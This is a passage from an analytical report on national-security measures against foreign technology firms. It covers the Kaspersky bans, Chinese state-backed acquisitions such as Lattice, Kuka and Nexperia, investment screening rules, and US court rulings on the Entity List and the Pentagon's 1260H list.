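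Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives the company's version of events. Company staff searched old records and found one matching case, from September 2014, on a computer in the Baltimore area. Kaspersky's software had detected malware from the Equation Group, a hacking group that the company was investigating and that many people believe is part of the NSA. The customer had left Kaspersky Security Network (KSN) and automatic file submission switched on, according to Kaspersky Lab's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident*.

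The files the software uploaded included a compressed archive containing the malware. An analyst opened it and found what looked like the malware's source code and four Word documents with classification markings. He told Eugene Kaspersky, the founder and chief executive, who ordered staff to delete the archive. The company kept only the malware programs and said it had found no sign that the archive ever left its network.

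Kaspersky confirmed that its software had copied classified documents from an American's computer to its own servers. The copying required no bad intent, because a routine signature had matched real malware. What happened next is much harder to check, because the company investigated itself and deleted the archive, destroying the best evidence of what it had taken. It did offer its data for an independent audit.

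Kaspersky also suggested innocent explanations for the newspaper stories. On 4 October 2014 the user had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor, so other hackers could have taken the files. That is possible, but it does not explain why officials believed the hackers had found the computer through Kaspersky. The company also found that in 2015 an analyst had written a signature containing words such as "secret", because the malware he was studying searched for files with those names. An intruder watching his screen could have misunderstood the signature's purpose. This might explain part of what the Israelis reportedly saw, but it does not explain a search for American code names.

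### The American bans

The US government acted before these stories appeared. In May 2017 a senator asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no. In September the Department of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to begin removing the company's products within 90 days. In December Congress used Section 1634 of its annual defence law to bar every federal body from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services, starting in October 2018.

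Kaspersky sued, arguing that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) noted that no court had found against it, and that Homeland Security officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that it had ever facilitated a breach of government systems.

An appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in November 2018. Judge David Tatel accepted that Congress had singled out Kaspersky but called the ban "prophylactic, not punitive" (Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*). Experts had told Congress that Russia could use the software to get into federal computers with or without the company's cooperation. Kaspersky had proposed less restrictive alternatives, such as barring it from new contracts, but Tatel pointed out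 that such a bar would have left its software on government machines. The judges did not need to decide whether Kaspersky had done anything wrong. They also did not rule on whether Homeland Security's original order was justified, because cancelling it would not have helped Kaspersky while the broader law stood.

In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the ban to private customers, its first prohibition under new powers over foreign technology suppliers. Kaspersky could not sign up new American customers from 20 July, and could not send updates to existing ones or run KSN on their computers from 29 September. Antivirus software soon becomes ineffective without updates. The ban also covered other companies' products that contained Kaspersky's code, but not purely informational services such as training and threat reports.

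The Treasury Department sanctioned twelve senior Kaspersky staff, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Commerce Department Bans Kaspersky Software in US* (2024). It cited their work in Russia's technology sector and did not sanction Eugene Kaspersky or the company. The Commerce Department added three Kaspersky companies to the Entity List, accusing them of actual misconduct in cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities, but published no evidence.

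In September 2024 Kaspersky's software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed UltraAV, an antivirus program from another company. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but some complained that a program they had never chosen had appeared on their machines. The switch was meant to keep customers protected, but it showed that a vendor with this access could also install something harmful.

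### Germany's warning

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, advised customers to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software on 15 March 2022, three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It rated the risk as high. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), BSI had no proof of a concrete threat but reasoned that Russian authorities could force the company to cooperate. Kaspersky's German subsidiary sought an emergency court order against the warning but lost in Cologne and, on 28 April, on appeal in Münster. Judges assess the merits only briefly in emergency proceedings.

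BSI's warning about Kaspersky was still in force in February 2026 and remained the only one it had ever issued publicly against a product, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*. Kaspersky had demanded its removal that January. German law now requires BSI to take down a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient signs of danger. In letters published as *Kaspersky-Warnung*, Jochen Michels, the company's European public affairs director, wrote that no security incident had borne out BSI's fears in almost four years.

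Michels also quoted minutes of a December 2025 BSI management meeting, at which an official argued that withdrawing the warning would needlessly raise doubts. This was a weak argument because the legal test concerns danger, not BSI's reputation. The official argued more convincingly that the facts had not changed, since Russia could still compel the company and the software still had the same privileges. However, Michels chose the extracts and says that the responsible department had recommended removing the warning.

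By June 2026 Kaspersky was lobbying to restrict BSI's warnings to flaws that a manufacturer can fix with an update, according to the Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2026). This would rule out warnings based on a company's home country, like the one from 2022.

Governments still disagree about Kaspersky's software. Ukraine added it to a list of prohibited software in June 2026, the Ukrainian news site Internetua reported. Michels says that Spain's national cryptology centre has approved the company's security products for its "high" security category.

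### Access and legal power as the standard

The Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky software mainly because the company is subject to Russian law and its software has deep access to customers' computers. Kaspersky's founder and majority owner lives in Russia, a Russian company holds its intellectual property, and much of its development takes place there. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Huawei's lawyers, by contrast, denied that Chinese law could compel that company to do anything malicious.

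Given both facts, the department reasoned, Russia could use the software to read files, install malware or withhold updates from chosen customers. Kaspersky could also help Russian hackers without touching a customer's computer, by giving them a list of machines running vulnerable software and telling them about flaws that its analysts had found before anyone else. The department did not need to find that Kaspersky wanted to do any of this, and it considered how well the software caught viruses irrelevant.

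The best argument for this standard is that proof of intent would come too late, if at all. A secret order from the FSB would leave no public trace, and a covert search would look like ordinary scanning. Honest managers offer little protection if they cannot lawfully refuse such an order. Tatel wrote that Congress need not wait for threats to "cause empirically provable consequences". His argument is strongest for the government's own computers, since any customer may stop buying a product it distrusts. He stressed that everyone else remained free to buy Kaspersky's software. The 2024 ban took that choice away, so it needs a stronger justification than the one he accepted. The department could argue that one customer's infected computer can be used to attack others, but that is a weaker reason to stop a household from taking the risk.

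The strongest objection is that the same reasoning would condemn security companies from many countries. All antivirus software needs similar access, and many governments can secretly compel companies to help them. British ministers can order companies to maintain the means of interception. American law lets intelligence agencies demand foreigners' communications from American providers, so a German or Indian official who applied the standard consistently would have to distrust American vendors too. A vendor can also do serious damage without any government's involvement. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

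The American rules avoid this result by covering only countries the government has named as foreign adversaries. In 2024 these were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela (International Trade Insights, 2024). Russia's record of hacking American targets is a good reason to treat it differently from Britain. But this approach makes the ban depend on a judgement about Russia's intentions as well as on its laws, and each government will draw up its own list of adversaries.

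Kaspersky argued in 2018 that Congress should have restricted every security company that does business in Russia or has servers there. Judge Tatel replied that Congress could reasonably see Kaspersky's ties to Russia as different in degree and kind. That is fair, because a foreign company can close a Moscow office, while Kaspersky's owner, headquarters and many of its engineers are in Russia.

A company judged by this standard also has almost no way to clear itself. Four years without a known incident would count in its favour if investigators could expect to detect misuse, but they probably couldn't. The standard is therefore reasonable for a government choosing software for sensitive networks, but failing it doesn't show that Kaspersky has helped Russian intelligence.

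### Code review, audits and Swiss storage

Kaspersky responded with its Global Transparency Initiative. It opened centres, the first in Zurich in 2018, where governments and business customers can examine its source code, updates and detection rules. Reviewers can also build the program from that code and compare it with the version customers receive.

Source code review is a useful check for a secret function in the program, and it makes planting one riskier. But a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary programming mistake, and reviewers cannot examine millions of lines closely enough to find every one. The detection rules also change daily, so a review soon goes out of date. More importantly, the most worrying function is the openly advertised uploading of suspicious files, and source code doesn't show who reads those files afterward. A reviewer who had examined the software in 2014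 would have found that it uploaded suspicious archives, as Kaspersky advertised, and would have had no reason to object.

Audits address part of that gap. From August 2024 to July 2025, outside auditors examined how Kaspersky develops and releases its antivirus databases, and according to Michels they confirmed that its controls protect the process from tampering. Kaspersky also says that a second group of staff reviews each new signature, and that competitors routinely analyse its signatures and would expose an improper one. These controls would make it hard for a corrupt employee to act alone, but they offer less protection against a state order to the managers who run them.

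Kaspersky also moved the processing and storage of North American users' threat data to Switzerland. Servers in Zurich are subject to Swiss law, and Russian police cannot simply seize them. But the Commerce Department objected that staff in Russia could still access the company's systems remotely, and that its leaders could change its internal data policies at any time. Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staff, but the department saw little value in this while they remained connected to the rest of the company.

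In October 2026 Kaspersky's customer portal, VPN and password manager failed worldwide after drone attacks in Russia, according to WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026). The company said the protection on customers' own computers still worked. If the attacks caused the failure, important services still depended on Russian infrastructure eight years after the first centre opened.

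Customers can limit the risk by switching off KSN, or by using a version for large organisations that keeps file data inside their own networks. Both reduce what leaves the computer, but the program still needs updates from Kaspersky. To remove the Russian government's legal power over the product, Kaspersky would have to move its ownership, development and update systems out of Russia. Its lawyers suggested in the 2018 case that Congress could have made leaving Russia a condition of federal sales, but Tatel thought this would replace one heavy burden with another.

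## Acquisitions and venture stakes by state-backed Chinese firms

A company's owner can lawfully read its designs, question its engineers, appoint its managers and move production abroad. That is far more access than Kaspersky got from having its software on customers' computers, which was why American officials distrusted the company. Sinovel had to hire its supplier's engineer to get source code that an owner could have asked for. Prosecutors have little to charge when technology leaves through an owner, so governments try to review purchases before they happen.

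### What an investor can learn

The access depends on the kind of stake.

| Route | What the investor can lawfully learn | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full purchase | Almost everything the company knows | Export controls, and any conditions attached to approval |
| Minority stake with a board seat or information rights | Plans, budgets and technical progress | Directors' duties and the investment contract |
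| Stake through a fund | Usually financial results, unless the fund's managers pass on more | The fund's rules and its managers' independence |
| Joint venture | Whatever technology the partner contributes, and the skills its staff teach | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce once staff have learned the work |

State money is hardest to trace when it comes through a fund. The managers of a private equity or venture fund invest money from limited partners, who normally have no say in what it buys. A start-up's list of shareholders shows the fund but not the limited partners. Danhua Capital, a California venture fund set up by a Stanford physicist, invested in American start-ups with money that came partly from a company owned by the Beijing city government.

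### Canyon Bridge's bid for Lattice

Lattice Semiconductor, based in Oregon, makes programmable logic devices, chips whose circuits customers configure after buying them. In November 2016 it agreed to sell itself for $1.3 billion to Canyon Bridge Capital Partners, a private equity firm in Palo Alto. Canyon Bridge had launched that year, and Lattice was its first announced deal, according to a Reuters report carried by Fortune (2017).

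Weeks later Reuters traced the money through about a dozen Chinese corporate filings. China Economic Review's *Reuters*, which summarizes the findings, says the investment originated with the State Council. Canyon Bridge's main investor was China Reform Fund, a unit of China Reform Holdings. The government held China Reform Holdings through SASAC, the agency that also oversaw Pangang. Reuters could not determine whether China Reform Holdings had other sources of finance, or whether its ownership had changed since the filing (Fortune, 2016). But Canyon Bridge's lawyers had said publicly that its funding came "predominately" from China Reform Fund, so the link between the two was not in dispute.

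The fund's ties to the Chinese state are easier to prove than any instructions the state gave it. One founder, Benjamin Chow, had held a senior job at China Reform's fund management business, but he had also worked for the American investment firm Warburg Pincus, according to AVCJ, a news service covering Asian private equity. His background would fit a fund pursuing state aims or one looking for profitable chip companies.

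As Lattice's owner, Canyon Bridge would have had access to the company's chip designs and the software customers use to configure the chips. The White House cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the buyer's ties to the Chinese government, and the American government's use of Lattice products. The last concern is separate from espionage, because a hostile owner could tamper with chips or stop supplying them.

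The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of government departments that examines foreign purchases for security risks, reviewed the deal. China Economic Review's *China-backed fund in third bid for US chip deal approval* reported that Canyon Bridge was trying to convince the panel that it would run Lattice without influence from the Chinese state. According to the law firm White & Case, the companies went through three 75-day rounds of review and reportedly offered conditions to reduce the risk, which the panel did not accept. CFIUS referred the deal to President Donald Trump, who blocked it on 13 September 2017, and Lattice kept its technology. This was only the fourth deal that an American president had blocked under the CFIUS law.

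In 2017 Canyon Bridge bought Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics processors, for £550 million (NBC New York (2021)). In April 2020 China Reform tried to put four directors on Imagination's board, but backed down after British members of parliament objected. The attempt shows that a state investor may not remain passive, despite the assurance Canyon Bridge had given in its bid for Lattice. It does not show a plan to take the technology, because an investor that has supplied most of the money commonly wants seats on the board.

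### Midea's purchase of Kuka

Kuka, based in the Bavarian city of Augsburg, makes robot arms for car factories and other plants. In 2016 Midea, a Chinese maker of household appliances, offered €115 a share, which valued Kuka at about €4.5 billion, and acquired roughly 95% of the company. The German economy minister looked for a European alternative without success, and in August his ministry decided not to open a formal review. CFIUS reviewed the deal because Kuka had American operations, and approved it after Kuka agreed to sell its American aerospace business.

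Midea had looser ties to the state than Canyon Bridge did. It was not a state-owned enterprise, and its founder, He Xiangjian, controlled it. Branches of the state-owned Industrial and Commercial Bank of China lent it money for the purchase, and robotics was a priority in Made in China 2025. But a large bank would probably have lent to a profitable appliance maker buying a well-known company even without the plan. Midea also had its own reasons to want robots, since its factories employed many people and Chinese wages were rising.

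Buying Kuka gave Midea access to the company's robot controllers and software, and potentially to data about its customers' production lines. German carmakers worried about that data. Midea signed an agreement, valid until the end of 2023, to keep Kuka's headquarters and jobs in Germany and to protect customers' data. In 2018 Midea and Kuka formed joint ventures in China to make robots and automation equipment. Kuka's chief executive left at the end of that year, well before his contract ended, and in 2022 Midea forced out the last small shareholders.

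Some of Kuka's know-how has presumably moved to China with its owner's permission. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the purchase, because China is the world's largest market for industrial robots and Kuka would have had reason to expand there under any owner. Germany nevertheless tightened its rules on foreign investment in 2017, and the next year it lowered the threshold for reviewing stakes in sensitive companies from 25% to 10%.

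### Wingtech's money

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, mass-produces simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of them for cars. It was part of Philips and then of the Dutch chipmaker NXP, which sold it in 2017 to a Chinese consortium that included the investment firms JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital. AidData, a research laboratory at the American university William & Mary, found that Chinese state banks had lent about $800 million for the purchase. Wingtech, a Chinese manufacturer of phones and other electronics, took control from JAC Capital in December 2019 (Nexperia, 2019) and later bought the remaining shares.

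In 2021 Datenna, a Dutch company that researches Chinese investments for governments, traced almost 30% of Wingtech's shares to the Chinese state. A CNBC report carried by NBC New York named two of the holders, investment companies linked to the cities of Wuxi (9.76%) and Kunming (5.67%). The report described Wingtech as "heavily backed by the Chinese Communist Party", which is stronger than the figures support. Several state bodies with separate stakes may not act together, and a city may invest mainly to attract factories. Wingtech is a private company with substantial state support. Its founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was still its controlling shareholder in October 2025, according to The Wire China's *Wingtech in the News* (2025), which also listed municipal and provincial governments among the owners.

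In December 2024 the US government put Wingtech, JAC Capital and Wise Road on the Entity List for helping Beijing acquire companies with sensitive chip-making abilities and move them to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024). The notice did not describe the evidence. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms, including Nexperia.

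### The Dutch intervention

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The order's stated aim was to keep Nexperia's products available in an emergency, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributed the concern to the improper transfer of "product assets, funds, technology, and knowledge to a foreign entity" by Zhang, who was also Nexperia's chief executive.

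The most specific claims about the know-how come from unnamed sources. They said Zhang had already sent chip designs and machine settings from the Manchester factory to a Chinese plant owned by Nexperia's parent, and that he planned to move equipment from Hamburg, close a research centre in Munich and cut 40% of the European staff. The Prague Security Studies Institute's *Nexperia and Wingtech* (2025) collects these claims but adds no evidence of its own. The institute wants governments to ban investment in Wingtech. If the claims are true, the machine settings he sent would be valuable, like those in Micron's files. But a parent company ordinarily has the right to use its subsidiary's designs, so the dispute is about whether Zhang harmed Nexperia by moving them.

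On 7 October the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over company management, suspended Zhang. It also appointed a director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with an administrator, according to *Government intervention*, an account by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The judges acted for separate reasons, citing conflicts of interest and broken commitments to the Dutch government. One conflict involved WingSkySemi, a Shanghai chip factory that Zhang also controlled. According to Nexperia's managers, he wanted the company to order up to $200 million of silicon wafers from the factory in 2025, when it needed at most $80 million.

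That allegation suggests Zhang was pursuing private interests more than following state orders. The threat of American sanctions is another possible commercial motive, because a company about to lose access to American technology has a reason to build up production in China. In February 2026 the court found signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" without consulting colleagues, and ordered a formal investigation that could take more than six months (The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*). Wingtech's lawyers portrayed him as a businessman guiding the company through geopolitical trouble. The court's rulings so far concern how he managed Nexperia, and none establishes that he stole its technology or that Beijing told him to move it.

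After the Dutch acted, Beijing temporarily blocked exports of Nexperia chips from China, and Honda and other carmakers had to stop some production. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025, saying the risk of production moving to China had passed. NL Times quoted two Dutch legal scholars who thought he had doubted the measure from the start. The court's restrictions stayed in force because they did not depend on the government's order.

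### One company in two parts

In October 2025, Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen. They included the Dongguan plant, which had supplied about 70% of Nexperia's shipments by cutting wafers made elsewhere into chips and packaging them (Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026)). Headquarters accused the Chinese operation of refusing to pay and halted wafer deliveries, and the Chinese operation turned to domestic suppliers. In August 2026 its top executive claimed that it had gone from the cutoff to mass production on 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months, according to Zhang's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. If this is even partly true, the intervention kept the European factories in Europe but sped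 up the growth of a competitor in China.

Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, mostly from losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech reported a net loss of 8.7 billion yuan, about $1.3 billion, for the same year, according to The Standard's *Nexperia says it is not trying to harm Wingtech shareholders* (2026).

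Wingtech and Nexperia are now suing each other in two countries. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan in Dongguan, where a court has frozen Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in Amsterdam from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they built a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects all the allegations.

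On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber allowed the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia to look for new investors. It also told Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and set fines of up to €300 million (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership and are not seeking to divide Nexperia. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

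The Netherlands had no general law for screening foreign purchases when Chinese buyers acquired Nexperia. By 2025 Dutch authorities could suspend the company's chief executive, but they could not recover the knowledge held by its Chinese subsidiaries.

### Venture stakes and state loans in numbers

The best-known attempt to measure Chinese venture investment in the United States is *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a 2018 study by Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh for the Defense Department's innovation office in Silicon Valley. They found that Chinese investors took part in 10% to 16% of American venture deals between 2015 and 2017, including deals in artificial intelligence, robotics and virtual reality. They argued that the United States had no complete picture of these investments and that CFIUS could not review many of them.

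The study counted a deal even if the Chinese investor supplied only a small part of the money, and the investors it counted included private companies such as Tencent and Baidu as well as state funds. Its figures are evidence of exposure but do not establish that technology was transferred, because the study did not measure how often investors obtained technical information or passed any on to China.

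AidData's *Chasing China* (2025) measures state money more directly by tracking lending and grants from Chinese state institutions. It counted about $2.2 trillion between 2000 and 2023, with the United States as the largest recipient. The share of lending for foreign acquisitions that went to sensitive sectors such as chips and robotics rose from under half to almost nine-tenths after China adopted Made in China 2025. Industrial policy therefore probably influenced which purchases the banks financed. But state bank loans are often ordinary commercial loans, as Midea's may have been, and the totals also include many projects unrelated to technology.

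### Screening since 2018

When Canyon Bridge bid for Lattice, CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 also let it review minority stakes in American companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must give the investor a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions. Some deals require a filing before completion. A foreign limited partner is generally exempt from review if an American manager runs the fund and the partner gets none of these rights.

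CFIUS stops few of the deals it reviews. In 2023 companies filed 233 full notices and abandoned 14 of the deals, about 6%, some of them for commercial reasons. The president blocked none that year. These figures understate the effect of CFIUS review because they leave out buyers who never bid and sellers who turned buyers away.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, requires buyers to notify the government of deals in 17 sensitive areas and lets ministers undo some completed deals. Nexperia was an early target. It had bought Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales, for £63 million in 2021, and the government at first declined to intervene. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. It later sold the whole factory to the American company Vishay for $177 million.

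In the European Union, each member state decides whether to block a purchase. Under rules in force since October 2020, governments share information about deals and the European Commission can give an opinion on them. Members blocked about 1% of the deals they formally decided on in 2023. In December 2025, EU legislators agreed on a revision that requires every member to have a screening system.

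China also restricts sales that would transfer technology abroad. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its export control list, which gave it a say over any sale of the video app TikTok by its Chinese owner, ByteDance.

### The case against stricter screening

Critics of investment screening argue that most foreign investors, including many with state money, want a financial return. A venture fund makes money when its companies succeed, and would struggle to find new ones if it became known for leaking their secrets. Some sellers also have few other buyers. Canyon Bridge bought Imagination after Apple, its largest customer, said it would stop using its technology.

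Delay can be as harmful as a refusal. Lattice spent 225 days in CFIUS reviews, longer than a start-up with six months of cash could wait. The exemption for passive limited partners reduces this harm by letting in money from investors who get no access to technology. The exemption relies on fund managers keeping technical information from their investors, which outsiders can rarely check.

It is hard to measure how much capital start-ups have lost because of the new American law. Chinese venture investment in the United States fell after 2018, but the law was probably only one of the causes. Beijing had begun restricting money leaving China in late 2016, and relations between the two governments were worsening.

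## How governments decide that a firm is state-directed or military-linked

CFIUS and its counterparts abroad review foreign acquisitions. Governments also put companies they distrust on lists that restrict trade with them. Few of the criteria for listing depend on whether a government directs the company. A firm can be listed because of where it has its headquarters, what it might do with American chips, or which Chinese agency once recognised its laboratory.

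### The Entity List

The heaviest American restrictions usually come from the Commerce Department's Entity List, which stopped Jinhua's factory in 2018. An End-User Review Committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides by majority vote which companies to add. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. The committee can use classified intelligence, and the published notice often gives only a sentence or two of explanation.

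The committee does not have to find any tie to a foreign state, or even any past misconduct. In November 2026 the department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's AI chips. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not claim in the rule that any diversion had taken place. As with Jinhua, officials will by default refuse licences for exports to the seven companies.

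A vote to add a company does not always lead to a listing. In 2025 the committee approved adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 others, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The administration had not published the additions by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but the list had not grown since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. None of the seven companies added in November was in China.

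A company on the Entity List can ask the committee to remove it, but removal requires a unanimous vote and the company cannot appeal. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which American courts normally review agency actions. Companies on the Entity List therefore lack the legal argument that has worked best against the Defense Department's list.

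### Companies that listed firms own

Until September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary unless the US Commerce Department listed it too. The Affiliates Rule, which applied to Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%. *BIS's 50% Rule* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies are enough to trigger the rule.

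The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed firm owns half of one foreign company, and that company owns half of another, the rule covers both, although the listed firm's economic interest in the second is only 25%. Under the immunity test in the first Pangang ruling, by contrast, only direct ownership counted.

Ownership is easier to check than control, but the ownership test misses some of the firms a government would worry about most. It does not automatically cover a company when a listed firm holds 49% of its shares and has the right to appoint its whole board. It also leaves out American companies, even those wholly owned by a listed firm.

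The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The United States suspended it in November 2025 under a trade truce in which China suspended limits on rare earth exports. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had extended the truce. The department can restore the rule without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), and it has not announced whether it will change the text.

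### The list of Chinese military companies

The Defense Department's list comes closer to a test of state ties. Section 1260H of the 2021 defence law requires the department to identify "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. To qualify, a company must do commercial business and meet one of two other criteria.

Under one test, a company qualifies if any of certain Chinese bodies owns or controls it, directly or indirectly, or if it acts as an agent of one of them. These bodies include the armed forces, the Ministry of State Security, the industry ministry, the defence industry regulator SASTIND, and SASAC, the agency that oversees Pangang. Since December 2024, a company also qualifies if it is "affiliated with" one of them, which Congress defined as being "in close formal or informal association".

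The other test covers "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. A company can qualify by knowingly receiving government help through science programmes that "the Chinese military industrial planning apparatus" started. Congress has added other ways to qualify, including selection by the Chinese government as a "Single Champion", a title for leading manufacturers in narrow product lines.

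The Pentagon published its current 1260H list in June 2026, with 188 companies, according to CNA's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counted 10 removals and 65 additions, 48 of them subsidiaries of companies already listed. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the only notable difference from a version the Pentagon announced and withdrew in February was that the June list kept two memory chipmakers, CXMT and Yangtze Memory.

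*WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, gives an unusually detailed account of how one company got on the department's list. WuXi AppTec does research and manufacturing for drug companies and earns about 70% of its revenue from American customers. It briefed the department in August 2024, answered written questions, and did not appear on the next list. In October 2025 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to Congress that the department should add WuXi and several other companies. WuXi did not know about the letter when it met officials again in November to argue its case.

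The department published a list naming WuXi in February 2026 and withdrew it about an hour later. On 8 June WuXi sent Feinberg a rebuttal, and within hours the department posted a new list that included the company. The published reason was the same single sentence as in February, which claimed that WuXi had an indirect ownership link to SASAC and was indirectly affiliated with SASTIND and the armed forces. Officials had set out the evidence in an internal report dated 29 May, which WuXi did not see until after it sued.

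Listing bars a company from Defense Department contracts and from some Homeland Security and Energy Department money, but it does not freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from selling to it. From 2027 the Defense Department will also be unable to buy a listed company's products through third parties. Biotechnology firms face a further risk, because only listed companies can be placed on a second list that will restrict federal contractors from using their services.

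### What judges have required

The legal standard strongly favours the Defense Department. Judges ask whether its findings rest on "substantial evidence", which means only what a reasonable person might accept as adequate, rather than deciding for themselves whether a company serves the Chinese military. They defer further on national security.

Xiaomi, a phone maker, won the first important case in March 2021, under an older version of the law. The Defense Department's main evidence was Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. Judge Rudolph Contreras found this inadequate and blocked the listing, which the department dropped that May. He read "affiliated with" to require effective control or common ownership. That part of Xiaomi's argument would be much harder to win under the looser definition Congress adopted in 2024.

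In 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, the world's largest drone maker. Both companies appealed, and in August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the Hesai ruling and part of the DJI ruling.

The US Department of Defense needed only modest evidence against DJI. China's main economic planning agency had recognised the company as a National Enterprise Technology Center, and the department cited a news article describing the subsidies and tax breaks such centres receive. DJI objected that the article did not prove it had received any. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court held that the department could reasonably infer that it had. DJI also complained that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same recognition but were not on the list. The court rejected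 this because the department did not have to investigate every comparable company first.

DJI succeeded on a narrower point. Both sides agreed that the department also had to find that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, but the department had blacked out its entire explanation of that finding. Friedman had relied instead on evidence from elsewhere in the file, which a court may not do. He now has to decide whether to examine the classified version. The June 2026 list gives additional reasons for listing DJI, including a "Single Champion" title, so overturning the old listing might not help the company for long.

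Four days later, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the same court ruled for Hesai on procedure, holding that the department must normally show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before finalising a listing. The judges based this right on the harm to Hesai's reputation combined with its automatic exclusion from federal contracts. DJI had lost its own claim to advance notice because its lawyers did not argue the exclusion point on appeal. They argued instead that the listing largely shut DJI out of its trade, which was hard to maintain for the market leader. The judges left Hesai's listing in place while the department corrects its procedure.

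The department claimed in its report on WuXi that an investment fund tied to AVIC, the state-owned aerospace group, held 5.32% of the company. In WuXi's case, Judge James Boasberg found that officials had misread their sources, in which 5.32% was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. WuXi calculated that the fund had owned about 0.001% of the company, worth roughly $200,000.

The claims of affiliation rested on drug trials at Chinese hospitals linked to SASTIND-supervised universities or the military. The department described the trials as WuXi's studies, but its source listed WuXi or a subsidiary only as an outside laboratory. The source also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital of one of those universities. Boasberg wrote that the department's reasoning would make Michigan a Chinese military company.

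On 7 August the judge temporarily barred the department from enforcing the listing. He did not rule that WuXi has no state ties, and the department could try again with better evidence. Three claims against WuXi failed because the sources did not support them, even though they sounded stronger than the one weak but accurately described fact that was enough to support part of the case against DJI.

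### Suppliers from "foreign adversaries"

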